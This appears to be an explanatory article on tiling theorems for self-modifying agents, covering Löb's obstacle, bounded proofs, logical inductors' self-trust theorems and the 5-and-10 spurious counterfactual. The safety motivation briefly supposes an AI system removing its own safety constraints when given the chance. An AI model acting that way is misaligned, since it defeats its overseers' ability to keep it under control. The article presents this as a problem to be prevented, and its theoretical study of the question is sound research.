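# Tiling theorems for bounded agents under logical uncertainty

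## What is a tiling theorem, and why is it hard for a bounded agent?

A tiling theorem states conditions under which an agent that can change itself or build other agents has no reason to abandon its current goals or way of making decisions. In this literature, an agent is any system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, and is nearly always an imagined computer program. The early work, from 2013, concerned programs that act only on formal proofs. Later work concerns programs with limited computing time, which have to act on uncertain beliefs, including beliefs about mathematics and about their own future choices.

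Suppose a program plans deliveries for a warehouse, with the goal that every order arrives by its due date. It can overwrite its planning code with a faster version, but first it has to determine whether the new version will still get the orders delivered on time. It cannot test the new version on every possible order book, because there are too many. It also cannot work out what the new version would do in the hard cases by solving them itself, because it needs the new version for the cases it cannot solve.

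An agent's *successor* is a later version of it, or a new agent it builds, that will act after it. A set of properties *tiles* if an agent that has them does not prefer to change them in itself or its successors. The word comes from geometry, and Yudkowsky's *Tiling agents theory* (2016) compares a line of similar successors to the repeating tiles that cover a plane. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) defines the same idea through trust, where an agent trusts another if it does not prefer to modify that other agent. The paper adds that any such claim must state which modifications are possible.

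Plenty of plausible agents fail to tile. An agent that breaks its promises whenever keeping them would be a disadvantage may find that nobody will deal with it. It would then do better to rewrite itself to keep its promises, which would change how it makes decisions, though it might keep its goal. This is why Demski and colleagues think that a desirable property will rarely tile alone. If the argument that the warehouse program will keep its goal depends on how the program weighs evidence, and the program has a reason to change how it does that, the argument stops applying after one generation. So a tiling theorem usually has to cover a whole design.

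Tiling theorems are of practical interest for AI safety. Demski (2024), in *Seeking Collaborators*, points out that if an AI system would remove its safety constraints when given the chance, its designers are "effectively in a fight with it". He would want the constraints to preserve themselves even if nobody intended to let the system modify itself.

### The Vingean principle

People sometimes have good reason to rely on a system whose actions they cannot predict. The wiki entry *Vingean reflection* gives the example of Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers did not know which moves it would make, but they knew how it searched through possible continuations of a game, and from this they could conclude that it was trying to win and was good at it.

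The *Vingean principle*, named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, requires that an agent's trust in its successor not depend on predicting the successor's particular actions. In formal work, this restricts the form of the agent's argument. The agent may reason about "every action that the successor takes", with the action inside a quantifier, but its argument may not rely on a list of the actions the successor will take.

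Ordinary decision theory breaks the rule. An expected utility maximiser picks the action with the highest average value, weighting each outcome by its probability, and the value of acting now depends on what the agent will do later. The textbook method, backward induction, solves the last decision first and works back to the present. Demski (2015), in *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, contrasts this with a Vingean agent, which can choose an action without entirely planning what it will do afterwards. The difference matters even in small problems. With two possible actions at each step and two possible observations after each action, ten steps produce 4^10 histories, a little over a million, and backward induction needs a plan for all of them before the agent makes its first move.

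### Proofs about a successor

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, 2013) therefore starts instead with agents that act on proofs. Each agent uses a formal system T, a set of axioms and rules strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. It takes an action only after finding a proof in T that the action is safe, meaning that the action achieves the goal or at worst changes nothing.

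This respects the Vingean principle. Suppose the parent is considering a successor that follows the same rule with the same system T. The parent can read the successor's code and verify that no action gets through without a proof. It need not know which actions those will be. Write s(b) for "action b is safe" and □s(b) for "T proves s(b)". The parent then knows, for every action b:

- if the successor takes b, then □s(b).

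What it needs, in order to approve the successor, is:

- if the successor takes b, then s(b).

The gap between the two lines looks trivial. The parent only has to add □s(b) → s(b), that is, if T proves an action safe, then the action is safe. The parent already acts on proofs in T, so it would seem odd for it not to accept this.

But T cannot prove this step in general. *Löb's theorem* states that if T proves □φ → φ for a sentence φ, then T proves φ itself. T can therefore prove that its own proofs of φ are reliable only when it can already prove φ.

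The short derivation uses three facts about provability: if T proves A, then T proves □A; T proves □A → □□A; and T proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B). It also uses a sentence L that refers to its own provability, for which T proves L ↔ (□L → φ). Such a sentence exists for any φ, by the same technique Gödel used for his incompleteness theorems.

1. Assume that T proves □φ → φ.
2. By the construction of L, T proves L → (□L → φ). Applying the facts about provability to this implication gives □L → (□□L → □φ).
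3. Since T also proves □L → □□L, it proves □L → □φ.
4. With the assumption, this becomes □L → φ.
5. But □L → φ is equivalent to L. So T proves L, and therefore proves □L.
6. From □L and □L → φ, T proves φ.

Now let φ be s(b) for some harmful action b, such as sending every van to the wrong city. If the parent could prove in T that every proof of safety is correct, it could prove □s(b) → s(b) for this action too, and by Löb's theorem it could then prove s(b), which says that b is safe. A parent that could approve its successor on these grounds could approve anything. The *Löbian obstacle* is that an agent that must prove its successor's actions good cannot, on general grounds, approve a successor that uses the same proof system.

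A parent agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker proof system, T, if the parent's own system has an extra axiom stating that T is sound. The parent can then trust proofs in T. But each successor is mathematically weaker than its parent, and after finitely many generations no soundness axioms are left. Starting with an infinitely tall tower of these axioms does not help, because ordinals measure the height of such towers, and any descending sequence of ordinals is finite.

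Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways around this problem, but both have odd features. The first is an endless sequence of systems. Each system may trust the next under a condition that holds at every stage, but no system in the sequence can prove that it holds at all stages. In the version built on ordinary arithmetic, the first system proves that standard set theory contains a contradiction. The second construction adds a symbol k for a whole number of unknown size. An agent may trust a proof only while k is above zero, and each generation lowers k by one. From outside the system, we can see that k may be arbitrarily large, but it is hard to say what an agent would mean by believing in k. The two constructions prove that successors of equal strength are possible in principle, but they are hardly designs that anyone would want to build.

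### Limited proofs

□φ means that a proof of φ exists, however long, while a real program would stop searching after some number of steps. One might therefore suspect that the difficulty comes from allowing proofs of any length, and that an agent that looks only for short proofs could avoid it.

Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, closed off much of this exit. Write □ₖφ for "φ has a proof of at most k characters". His theorem concerns a statement p(k) with the number k as a parameter, and a proof budget f(k) that depends on k. Suppose that T proves, in one general argument covering every k, that a proof of p(k) within the budget would make p(k) true:

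∀k: □_f(k) p(k) → p(k).

Then T proves p(k) for every k above some threshold. The budget has to grow fast enough to cover the characters used in each step of Löb's argument, above all in writing out a proof that another proof exists. Critch estimates that for practical theorem provers, the length of this proof is roughly proportional to the length of the original. In that case, any budget that grows faster than the logarithm of k is enough, which is a very mild requirement.

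Critch's own application is to cooperation. Two copies of a program play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does. Each copy cooperates if it finds a proof of at most k characters that the other will cooperate. For large k, both find the proof and cooperate, so the Löbian effect is helpful here. Most people expect both searches to fail, since each program's cooperation seems to depend on the other's. Critch reports that all the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he asked got it wrong at first.

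For successors it is not. Critch does not extend the result from cooperating programs to successors, but doing so seems justified. A parent that wants a single argument for approving successors at every proof budget needs exactly the theorem's premise. The theorem's conclusion then follows for all large budgets, whether or not the actions in question are safe.

The theorem concerns a general argument over all k, so it leaves an exception. For a fixed k and φ, T can prove □ₖφ → φ. The straightforward method is to check every text of up to k characters. If one of them proves φ, then φ follows, and if none does, □ₖφ is false and the implication holds trivially. With an alphabet of 100 symbols and k = 1,000, this means checking more than 10^2000 texts. The parent would also be checking in advance everything its successor might prove, which the Vingean principle was supposed to make unnecessary.

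### From proof to probability

It is unclear how much this obstacle matters if AI systems will not run on formal proofs. In comments that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy published, one respondent doubted that it was important but allowed that the case was not clear-cut. Fallenstein and Soares partly conceded the point in their 2015 paper *Vingean Reflection*. According to the abstract in *New report* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that sponsored much of this research, they thought it unlikely that real agents would base their behaviour entirely on proofs. They still defended proof-based agents as the best formal model of abstract reasoning then available. They called for theory that respects the Vingean principle, hoping it would carry over to more realistic agents.

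The obvious candidate was an agent that acts on high probability, a case Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had left open. Paul Christiano and colleagues had shown in 2013 that one can consistently assign probabilities to sentences, including sentences about those same probabilities, as long as the assignment describes itself only to within an arbitrarily small error. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, warned that resolving the obstacle would still require a computable version of the theory and a worked account of a self-modifying agent that used it.

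Stuart Armstrong, whom Demski and colleagues credit with the point, noted in the same year that Löb's theorem does not carry over to probabilistic reasoning. The derivation fails when "T proves A" is replaced by "A has probability at least 1 − a", for some small a. In the logical version, T could pass from □L to □□L without loss. A system that knows its own probabilities only approximately loses a little at this step. From "L has probability at least 0.99" it can conclude that L has probability at least 0.989 or 0.9899, but not 0.99. The self-referring sentence L requires the threshold at the end of the argument to match the one at the start. Step 5 fails because the final threshold is slightly lower.

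No cleverer derivation can repair this, because there is a counterexample. Let F be the contradiction 0 = 1. A reasonable system can prove that F has probability at most 0.01. It can therefore prove "if F has probability at least 0.9, then F is true", because the condition is false. If Löb's theorem held for probabilities, the system would have to prove 0 = 1.

So the argument that blocked the proof-based agent does not block a probabilistic one. But this falls short of a positive result, and Demski and colleagues note that Armstrong did not offer one. Demski has since given up on the proof-based route. In the discussion under *Seeking Collaborators*, he writes that probabilistic tiling results look strong enough, and that he would rather establish safety properties of a system as a whole than have it prove a safety condition for every action.

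### Uncertainty about what follows

Moving to probabilities creates another difficulty, because standard probability theory doesn't account for agents with limited computing power. For example, nobody has computed the digit in the 10^30th decimal place of pi, so a sensible person who had to bet on it would give each of the ten digits a probability of about 1/10.

Under the usual rules of probability this is a mistake, because logically equivalent statements must have the same probability. The definition of pi fixes the digit, so the statement "the digit is 7" is mathematically equivalent to either 0 = 0 or 0 = 1, and its probability must be 1 or 0. The rules assume *logical omniscience*, the idealisation that an agent already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. An agent without logical omniscience has *logical uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about facts that follow from what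 it knows but that it has not yet computed. Demski remarks that "computational uncertainty" would have been a clearer name.

A successor's decision is the same kind of fact as the digit of pi, because it follows from the successor's code and inputs. A logically omniscient parent that knew the code would know what the successor does with any given input, so there would be no Vingean problem to solve.

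Some early probabilistic models came close to granting agents this power. Jessica Taylor, Christiano and Fallenstein developed *reflective oracles*, imagined devices that let a program look ahead to the output of any computation, including its own. They gave theorists the first good way to describe a probabilistic agent that holds beliefs about itself. Demski objects that they make trust too easy, since anyone can trust an agent whose every action they can foresee, and no physical computer offers this kind of foresight. Logical uncertainty is the more realistic setting, and its main formal model is the logical inductor, a computable process that assigns prices to mathematical sentences and improves them over time.

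### Three tests

The history so far suggests three questions to put to any tiling theorem for bounded agents.

1. **Does the agent avoid predicting the successor's actions?** Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agents do, since they reason about all the successor's actions at once. An agent with a reflective oracle need not.
2. **Is the agent's reasoning computable within limits?** An unlimited search for proofs fails here, and so does the probability assignment of Christiano and colleagues, which they showed to exist without giving a way to compute it. A process that is computable but far too slow to be of use passes only in part.
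3. **Does the conclusion cover goals and decisions as well as beliefs?** An agent may be right to expect that its successor's estimates will be more accurate than its own, and still have reason to fear what the successor will do with them. The warehouse's new planner could forecast traffic better than the old one and yet count an order as delivered once the van has left the depot.

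## What does a logical inductor believe about its own future beliefs?

The warehouse program has to judge its new planning code before running it on the hard cases. It could try to predict how it will judge the code after more computing, and decide how far to rely on that later judgment. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a computable way to assign probabilities to mathematical sentences, and proves several theorems about how these probabilities relate to the ones the same program will assign later.

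### Sentences as bets

The method treats a probability as a price. For every sentence φ in a formal language, there is a share that pays $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. A *market* is a computable sequence of daily price lists, and Pₙ(φ) is the price of φ on day n. If Pₙ(φ) = 0.75, anyone may buy or sell shares of φ that day at 75 cents, which we can read as a probability of 75%.

A *deductive process* releases theorems day by day. In the standard example, by day n it has released every theorem of ordinary arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters. A *trader* is a strategy for choosing how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell, given the date and the prices so far. A trader is efficient if its strategy for day n can be computed in time polynomial in n.

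On a given day, a trader's holdings have a value under each assignment of "true" and "false" to sentences that is consistent with the theorems released so far, judged only by the logic of "and", "or" and "not". The trader *exploits* the market if these values, over all days, never fall below some fixed level but have no upper limit. The *logical induction criterion* (Definition 3.0.1) requires that no efficient trader exploit the market. A market that meets it is a logical inductor.

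Suppose a market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the deductive process releases a proof on day t, the trader could be down by at most 50t cents before then. It gains 50 cents every day afterward, so this market fails the criterion. A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose arithmetic proves "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ separately, and a trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents. Once the deductive process releases "φ or ψ", the trader's holdings, bought for $5, are worth at least $10 because at least one of the two sentences must be true. The criterion therefore requires the prices of related sentences to be consistent with each other, even when no proof will settle each sentence individually.

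The logical induction criterion also forces the market to assign high probability to some true sentences long before the deductive process confirms them. Suppose a simple rule generates a sequence of order books, and let φₙ state that the new planning code produces a schedule with no late orders for the n-th one. This is an *efficiently computable sequence*, since a program can write down φₙ in time polynomial in n, even if running the planner takes far longer. Suppose also that every φₙ is true, and that the deductive process can confirm it only by running the planner to the end. By Theorem 4.2.1, Pₙ(φₙ) still tends to 1. For large n, the price of φₙ is close to 1 on day n, though the confirmation may not arrive until day 2ⁿ. If the price kept dropping below 1 − ε, a trader could buy a share whenever the price was that low and it had no other share outstanding, wait for the proof, collect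 its dollar and repeat. It would gain at least ε infinitely often without ever risking more than a dollar.

If no efficient strategy can find a pattern in which sentences of a sequence are true, their prices converge to the frequency of true ones. For example, if certain remote digits of pi are unpredictable in this sense, the price of "this digit is a 7" tends to 0.1 along the sequence (Theorem 4.4.2).

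### How to compute the prices

The prices and the traders' orders depend on each other. Consider a sentence χ that is true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. A trader should buy χ at any price below 50 cents, because it then pays a dollar, and sell it at any other price, because it then pays nothing. If traders could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, they could exploit any price. The definition therefore requires a trader's orders to vary continuously with the prices, so a trader that buys χ at 40 cents and sells it at 60 must do neither at some price in between.

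Given continuity, the authors' algorithm computes each day's prices as follows.

1. It lists all efficient traders, by pairing every program with every polynomial time limit. A program that overruns its limit places no orders that day. On day n the algorithm considers only the first n traders on the list.
2. It gives each trader a budget of b dollars, for b = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and scales down its orders so that it can never lose more than that.
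3. It adds all these budgeted traders together into one large trader, in which the k-th trader with budget b has weight 2^(−k−b). The weights keep the large trader's possible losses finite. If any efficient trader could exploit the market, the large trader could too.
4. It searches for prices at which the large trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n, however the open questions turn out.

Such prices exist by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which states that a continuous map from a cube into itself leaves some point unchanged. Here the cube is the set of possible price lists for the sentences the large trader deals in. The map adds the trader's order for each sentence to its price and limits the result to between 0 and 1. For example, if the trader orders 0.7 − x shares of a single sentence when the price is x, the map sends every price to 0.7, where the trader orders nothing. In general,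 at a price list that the map leaves unchanged, the trader can only buy at $1 or sell at $0, and neither can make money. The algorithm tries lists of fractions until one comes close enough to meeting this condition.

Since 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, the large trader never gains more than a dollar in total. It therefore does not exploit the market, so no efficient trader does either. This completes the proof that computable logical inductors exist (Theorem 3.6.1). But the search takes a huge amount of computation, because it tests one price list after another against every relevant assignment of true and false. Garrabrant and colleagues call their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

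### Expected values of computations

A later price is a number, so to describe the market's beliefs about it, we must first define the market's expected value of a number. *Logical Induction* defines a *logically uncertain variable* as a formula that the background theory proves is true of exactly one number. One example is the output of a given program on a given input. The market is itself a program, so "the price of φₙ on day 2n" is another example, provided the theory is strong enough to describe computations.

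For a variable X between 0 and 1, the market's expected value on day n (Definition 4.8.2, with precision n) is:

Eₙ(X) = (1/n) × [Pₙ("X > 0") + Pₙ("X > 1/n") + … + Pₙ("X > (n−1)/n")].

Suppose that on day 10 the market gives X an equal chance of being 0.9 or 0.3. Both values exceed 0, 0.1 and 0.2, so the first three prices are 1. Only 0.9 exceeds the levels from 0.3 to 0.8, so the next six prices are 0.5. Neither value exceeds 0.9, so the last price is 0. The prices add up to 6, and a tenth of that is 0.6, the average of 0.9 and 0.3.

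The more familiar formula, which multiplies each value by its probability and adds the results, would give the same answer here. But early on, a market's prices may not yet reflect that X has only one value. Several values may then have high prices at once, and the sum could exceed 1. The paper's formula always gives a result between 0 and 1.

### Beliefs about today's prices

Suppose a sentence φₙ has a price of 0.6 on day n. The market assigns equal probability to prices of 0.9 and 0.3 on day 2n, perhaps because it will have finished a test run of the planner by then. The theorems concern whole sequences, so suppose there is a case like this for every large n. Below, "aₙ ≈ bₙ" means that aₙ − bₙ tends to zero as n grows.

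Theorem 4.11.1, on introspection, is about the market's knowledge of its current prices. Choose a lower bound aₙ, an upper bound bₙ and a small margin δₙ, which may shrink towards zero. If the price of φₙ lies between the bounds by more than the margin, the price of the sentence "aₙ < Pₙ(φₙ) < bₙ" is close to 1. If it lies outside them by more than the margin, the price of that sentence is close to 0. In the example, the market is nearly certain that its price for φₙ is between 0.55 and 0.65, and nearly certain that it is not between 0.7 and 0.8. Theorem 4.11.3 makes the same point with expected values:

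Pₙ(φₙ) ≈ Eₙ("Pₙ(φₙ)").

The quotation marks indicate that the market on day n is evaluating a description of its own price, and it must have learned what that description refers to. Here its estimate of that price is about 0.6, which is correct.

The margin resembles the small error in Christiano and colleagues' self-describing probabilities, but here an algorithm can compute the prices.

### Beliefs about later prices

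In ordinary probability theory, a reasoner's current belief is the average of the beliefs she expects to have after seeing new evidence. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of someone who knows that tomorrow's evidence will convince her that Miss Scarlet was the murderer, and who should therefore believe it today. The classical result does not cover logical inductors, because they change their prices through computation as well as evidence, but a version of the result still holds for them.

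Let f(n) be a day later than n, such as n + 1, 2n or 2ⁿ. The formal requirement is that f be a *deferral function*, meaning that f(n) is greater than n and a program can compute it in time polynomial in f(n). Theorem 4.12.1, on expected future expectations, states that for any efficiently computable sequence of variables Xₙ between 0 and 1:

Eₙ(Xₙ) ≈ Eₙ("E_f(n)(Xₙ)").

Theorem 4.12.2, "No Expected Net Update", is the special case for sentences:

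Pₙ(φₙ) ≈ Eₙ("P_f(n)(φₙ)").

In the example, the expected later price is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6, which equals today's price. The price will almost certainly rise or fall by 0.3, but today's prices imply that the two moves are equally likely.

Informally, a trader could exploit a market that kept pricing such sentences at 0.5 while expecting their later prices to average 0.6. It could buy a share of φₙ for 50 cents and sell, for 60 cents, a promise to pay the price of φₙ on day f(n). It can approximate this promise with shares in the sentences "the later price exceeds i/n", which are used to define the expected value. On day f(n) it sells its share of φₙ at that day's price, which covers what it owes, and keeps the 10 cents. The trader must be able to recognize day f(n) when it arrives, which the condition on deferral functions allows. It must also limit how much it has at stake while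 it waits for the deductive process to settle the promise.

### Self-trust

A market can expect its later price to equal its current price on average and still not trust the later price. Suppose a second market also prices φₙ at 0.6 and also expects a later price of 0.9 or 0.3 with equal probability, but gives φₙ a 30% chance of being true if the later price is 0.9 and a 90% chance if it is 0.3. The average is still 0.6, which is consistent with Theorem 4.12.2, but this market considers φₙ less likely to be true when its later price is higher.

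Theorem 4.12.3 rules this out. It allows both sides of the equation to carry a weight wₙ between 0 and 1 that depends continuously on the market's prices:

Eₙ("Xₙ · w_f(n)") ≈ Eₙ("E_f(n)(Xₙ) · w_f(n)").

If the weight is 1 when the later price is 0.9 and 0 when it is 0.3, the equation compares today's and tomorrow's estimates only in the case where the later price is high. Self-trust (Theorem 4.12.4) follows by choosing a weight that picks out later prices above some threshold pₙ. Write 1(φₙ) for the variable that is 1 if φₙ is true and 0 otherwise, and Ind_δ(x > y) for a softened test of whether x exceeds y. The softened test gives 0 if x is at most y, rises in a straight line as x goes from y to y + δ, and stays at 1 after that. Then:

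Eₙ("1(φₙ) · Ind_δₙ(P_f(n)(φₙ) > pₙ)") ≳ pₙ · Eₙ("Ind_δₙ(P_f(n)(φₙ) > pₙ)").

The sign ≳ means "at least, up to an error that tends to zero". If we divide both sides by the expected value on the right, we find roughly that the inductor's present estimate of a sentence, given that its later price for that sentence is above p, is at least about p.

The result follows from Theorem 4.12.3 with Xₙ = 1(φₙ), which lets us replace the truth value of φₙ on the left with its later price. That price is above pₙ whenever the softened test is above zero, so the product of the price and the test is at least pₙ times the test.

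With a threshold of 0.8 and a softening of 0.05, the test in the example gives 1 for a later price of 0.9 and 0 for 0.3, so its expected value is 0.5. The right-hand side is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so the theorem requires the market to value "φₙ is true and the later price is high" at about 0.4 or more. Dividing by 0.5 gives an estimate of at least about 0.8 for φₙ, given a high later price. The distrustful market values the combination at only 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, which violates the theorem. Theorem 4.12.3 is stronger and fixes the value at 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so the present estimate given a later price of 0.9 is about 0.9.

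This is also the sense in which a logical inductor expects its later beliefs to be more accurate. We can measure inaccuracy by the squared distance between a sentence's price and its truth value, which is 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false. Under its current beliefs, the trusting market's expected error is 0.24 for its present price of 0.6, but only 0.15 for its later price. The distrustful market's expected error for its later price is 0.51, so under its current beliefs it would do better to ignore that price.

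Self-trust fits the Vingean principle because the market doesn't need to predict which later price it will see. It also resembles the step □s(b) → s(b), which the proof-based agent could not take because of Löb's theorem. If φₙ is the statement that an action is safe and p is 0.95, the inductor gives the action a probability of at least about 0.95 of being safe, conditional on a later price above 0.95. Philosophers call a rule for adopting another's probabilities a deference principle, and self-trust is one in which the inductor defers to itself on a later day.

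A logical inductor also comes to trust the consistency of proof systems, up to a bounded proof length. For any computable function g, however fast it grows, the price of "no proof of at most g(n) symbols derives a contradiction from arithmetic" tends to 1 (Theorem 4.9.2). The same holds for stronger systems such as standard set theory, if they are consistent (Theorem 4.9.3). So a market that receives only theorems of arithmetic can trust systems stronger than arithmetic in this sense, whereas the parent with an extra soundness axiom could trust only weaker systems. But trusting that a system is consistent is weaker than trusting that everything it proves is true, and the price of the unrestricted claim that arithmetic is consistent stays below 1 even in the limit.

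### Why the threshold is soft

The self-trust theorem would be false if its formula used a plain yes-or-no test, though the formula would be easier to read. Let φₙ be the sentence "the price of φₙ on day f(n) will be below 0.5". Such sentences can refer to themselves by the technique used to construct L in the proof of Löb's theorem.

Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to a person whose friend owns a precise brain scanner. The friend asks how likely it is that the person will assign less than 80% to this very claim at 10 o'clock tomorrow. Becoming confident that the claim is true would make it false, and vice versa. Her probability ends up so close to 80% that she cannot tell whether the scanner will find it above or below. Theorem 4.11.2 shows that a logical inductor's prices for such claims also converge to the threshold, so a threshold of 0.5 gives prices that converge to 0.5.

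So the market expects the price of φₙ on day f(n) to be about 0.5, and by Theorem 4.12.2 today's price is about 0.5 too. The market therefore assigns a probability of about 0.5 to the later price being at least 0.5. By definition, φₙ is false if the later price is at least 0.5, so the value of "φₙ is true and the later price is at least 0.5" is about 0. A self-trust rule with a sharp threshold at 0.5 would require it to be at least 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

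The softened test avoids this because it cannot separate prices just above 0.5 from prices just below it. With a threshold of 0.48 and a softening of 0.01, it gives full weight to any later price above 0.49. For large n, this covers nearly all later prices, whether φₙ turns out true or false. The left-hand side is then about 0.5, the right-hand side is about 0.48, and the theorem holds. If the threshold is 0.5 with the same softening, later prices slightly above 0.5 get almost no weight, and both sides are close to 0.

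*Logical Induction* presents the softened theorem as both true and more desirable than the unsoftened version. If we tell the market that its later price for this φₙ will be exactly 0.5, it should now price φₙ near 0, since on this point its current estimate is better than its later one. If we tell it only that the later price will be extremely close to 0.5, it should price φₙ at about 0.5.

### What the theorems cover

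*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter version, states in its abstract that logical inductors "place strong trust in their own reasoning process". This is a fair summary of the theorems for long sequences and late days, but it is too strong for a single decision.

The theorems concern efficiently computable sequences of sentences and guarantee nothing about any single sentence. By Theorem 4.6.1, a logical inductor is still a logical inductor if every price is set to zero on day 23, or on any finite number of days. So if the warehouse program has to decide on day 23 whether to install the new planner, the criterion alone gives it no assurance about that day's prices. The guarantees hold in the limit, and no computable rule can determine in general how long a logical inductor will take to get close to that limit.

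The self-trust theorem is also weak when a change of mind looks unlikely. Suppose the market gives only a 1 in 1,000 chance to a later price above 0.8, and the theorem's error on that day is 0.001. The right-hand side is about 0.0008, which is smaller than the error, so the market could assign zero to the left-hand side without violating the theorem. It would then put no trust in the later price if that price did exceed 0.8. The error shrinks over time, but the problem remains if the chance of such a price shrinks at the same rate.

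These theorems also apply only to the later beliefs of the same market running the same algorithm, so they don't cover a successor that forms its probabilities in another way. They are about beliefs and don't address how those beliefs are used to make choices. For example, an inductor may trust its later price for "this schedule has no late orders", but the theorems don't address who will choose the schedule or for what purpose.

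Garrabrant and colleagues state that their algorithm does not make decisions, and their discussion of applications does not propose it as a design for agents that rewrite themselves. They describe logical induction as "a first step towards models of rational behavior" for settings where agents with limited powers of deduction must reason about themselves. They consider the kind of self-trust it achieves subtle enough to deserve its own paper.

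*Logical Induction* makes its most cautious claims about a question that any deciding agent faces. An agent comparing three actions must ask what would happen if its program returned each of them, though the program will return only one. The other two suppositions contradict facts about the program that a long enough computation would reveal. A logical inductor may well give sensible answers while those facts are unsettled, but the paper has no theorem that guarantees it.

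## Why does trusting future beliefs not amount to trusting future decisions?

A logical inductor can expect its later estimates to be better than its present ones and still have no assurance that it will later choose well. To make a choice, the agent compares its estimates for several actions, then takes only one of them. It can check its estimate for that action against what happens, but it gets no feedback to correct its estimates for the others.

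### From estimates to choices

The simplest way to turn a logical inductor into a decision maker is to estimate the result of each action and take the action with the highest estimate. Let Aₙ be the agent's action on day n, and let Uₙ be the resulting utility, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well the agent achieves its goal. For each possible action a, the agent computes its expected utility given that it takes a:

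Eₙ(Uₙ | Aₙ = a) = Eₙ(Uₙ · 1(Aₙ = a)) / Pₙ(Aₙ = a).

As before, 1(Aₙ = a) is 1 if the agent takes action a and 0 otherwise. This decision rule is a form of *evidential decision theory*, which treats the agent's action as evidence about the outcome.

Dividing by the probability of an action magnifies errors in the numerator when that probability is small. Suppose the warehouse program assigns a 50% probability to installing the new planner, and the numerator is 0.45. Its estimate for the new planner is then 0.9, and an error of 0.001 in the numerator changes that by only 0.002. If the probability is 0.1% instead, the same error can put the estimate anywhere between 0 and 1. The theorems on logical inductors guarantee that errors in the numerator tend to zero, but if the probability of the action shrinks just as fast, the estimate may never settle. An agent that predicts itself well assigns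 a probability near zero to every action it is going to reject, so its estimates are least reliable for those actions.

### A proof-based agent takes the $5

This can do a lot of damage even in a very easy decision problem. An agent may take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it cares only about money. It knows its own code and the rules of the problem.

The first example is a program that takes either $5 or $10, depending on what it can prove. A is the amount it takes, and U is the amount it ends up with. The program searches for proofs of statements of the form "if A = 5 then U = x, and if A = 10 then U = y". If it finds a proof of one in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

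Let φ be the statement "if A = 5 then U = 5, and if A = 10 then U = 0".

1. Suppose the search finds a proof of φ.
2. Since 5 is greater than 0, the program takes the $5.
3. Then A = 5 and U = 5, so the first half of φ is true.
4. A is not 10, and an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true in logic, so the second half of φ is true as well.
5. So if φ has a proof, φ is true. The proof system T can carry out this argument, and therefore proves □φ → φ.
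6. By Löb's theorem, T proves φ. The program finds the proof and takes the $5.

Because the search has a time limit, the last two steps really need Critch's bounded version of the theorem and a generous limit.

T proved "If A = 10 then U = 0", which is true because the program never takes the $10. The mistake is using it to predict what would happen if the program did take the $10. The result is a *spurious counterfactual*, a false belief about what an action would cause, which persists because the agent never takes that action.

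Proof-based agents have a known defence called the *chicken rule*, which says that if the program proves it will not take some action, it takes that action immediately. Step 2 then fails, because T cannot conclude that the program takes the $5 without ruling out that the program also proves "A is not 10" and so takes the $10. T could rule this out only by proving its own consistency, which Gödel showed is impossible for a consistent system of this kind.

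### An inductor takes the $5

*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) describes the same failure in an agent that uses a logical inductor. The agent takes the $5 if it estimates a higher utility for the $5 than for the $10, and otherwise takes the $10. Its utility is a tenth of the dollar amount it takes, so the true utilities are 0.5 for the $5 and 1 for the $10.

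One trader in the agent's market starts with most of the money and uses it to trade conditional contracts, which traders can build from ordinary shares. A contract on "utility, given that the agent takes the $10" pays out the utility if the agent takes the $10. If the agent takes the $5, the contract is void and the buyer gets the price back. If others bid 0.4 for this contract, the rich trader sells to them until the price is close to 0. It also holds the price of the contract on the $5 at about 0.5, which is accurate. The agent compares the two prices and takes the $5. This voids all the contracts on the $10, so the rich trader loses nothing and does the same the next day.

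Another trader may correctly value the $10 at 1. It can buy the contract for almost nothing, but it never collects a payout. The criterion of Garrabrant and colleagues rules out only unlimited gains at limited risk, and this trader gains nothing. The market can therefore be a logical inductor even if the agent takes the $5 forever.

The self-trust theorems hold for this agent too. It correctly expects to take the $5 on day 2n and get 0.5, and it expects its later estimates to agree with its present ones. It may not even prefer to modify itself. Replacing itself with a program that always takes the $10 is another action it never takes, so void contracts can keep the price of that action near zero as well. If trust means not preferring to modify, the agent then trusts its successor, even though both get only half of what they could.

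A fair objection to the example is that it is too easy. In the discussion under Garrabrant's post, Sam Eisenstat pointed out that the agent can prove what taking the $10 leads to. An inductor that gives proven statements probability 1, and keeps its probabilities consistent with simple logic, would take the $10. *Passing Troll Bridge* (2018) argues that the construction fails even for the original algorithm. Once a proof appears, buying shares in the proven statement cannot lose money, so the algorithm no longer limits how many a trader may buy. Even a small trader can then outbid the rich one.

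This weakens the example more than the problem, because Eisenstat described the $5 and $10 case as an illustration of harder ones, in which the agent lacks the computing power to prove what its actions lead to and has to generalise from experience. The warehouse program likewise cannot prove how the new planner would do on next year's orders.

### Exploration and the reason to remove it

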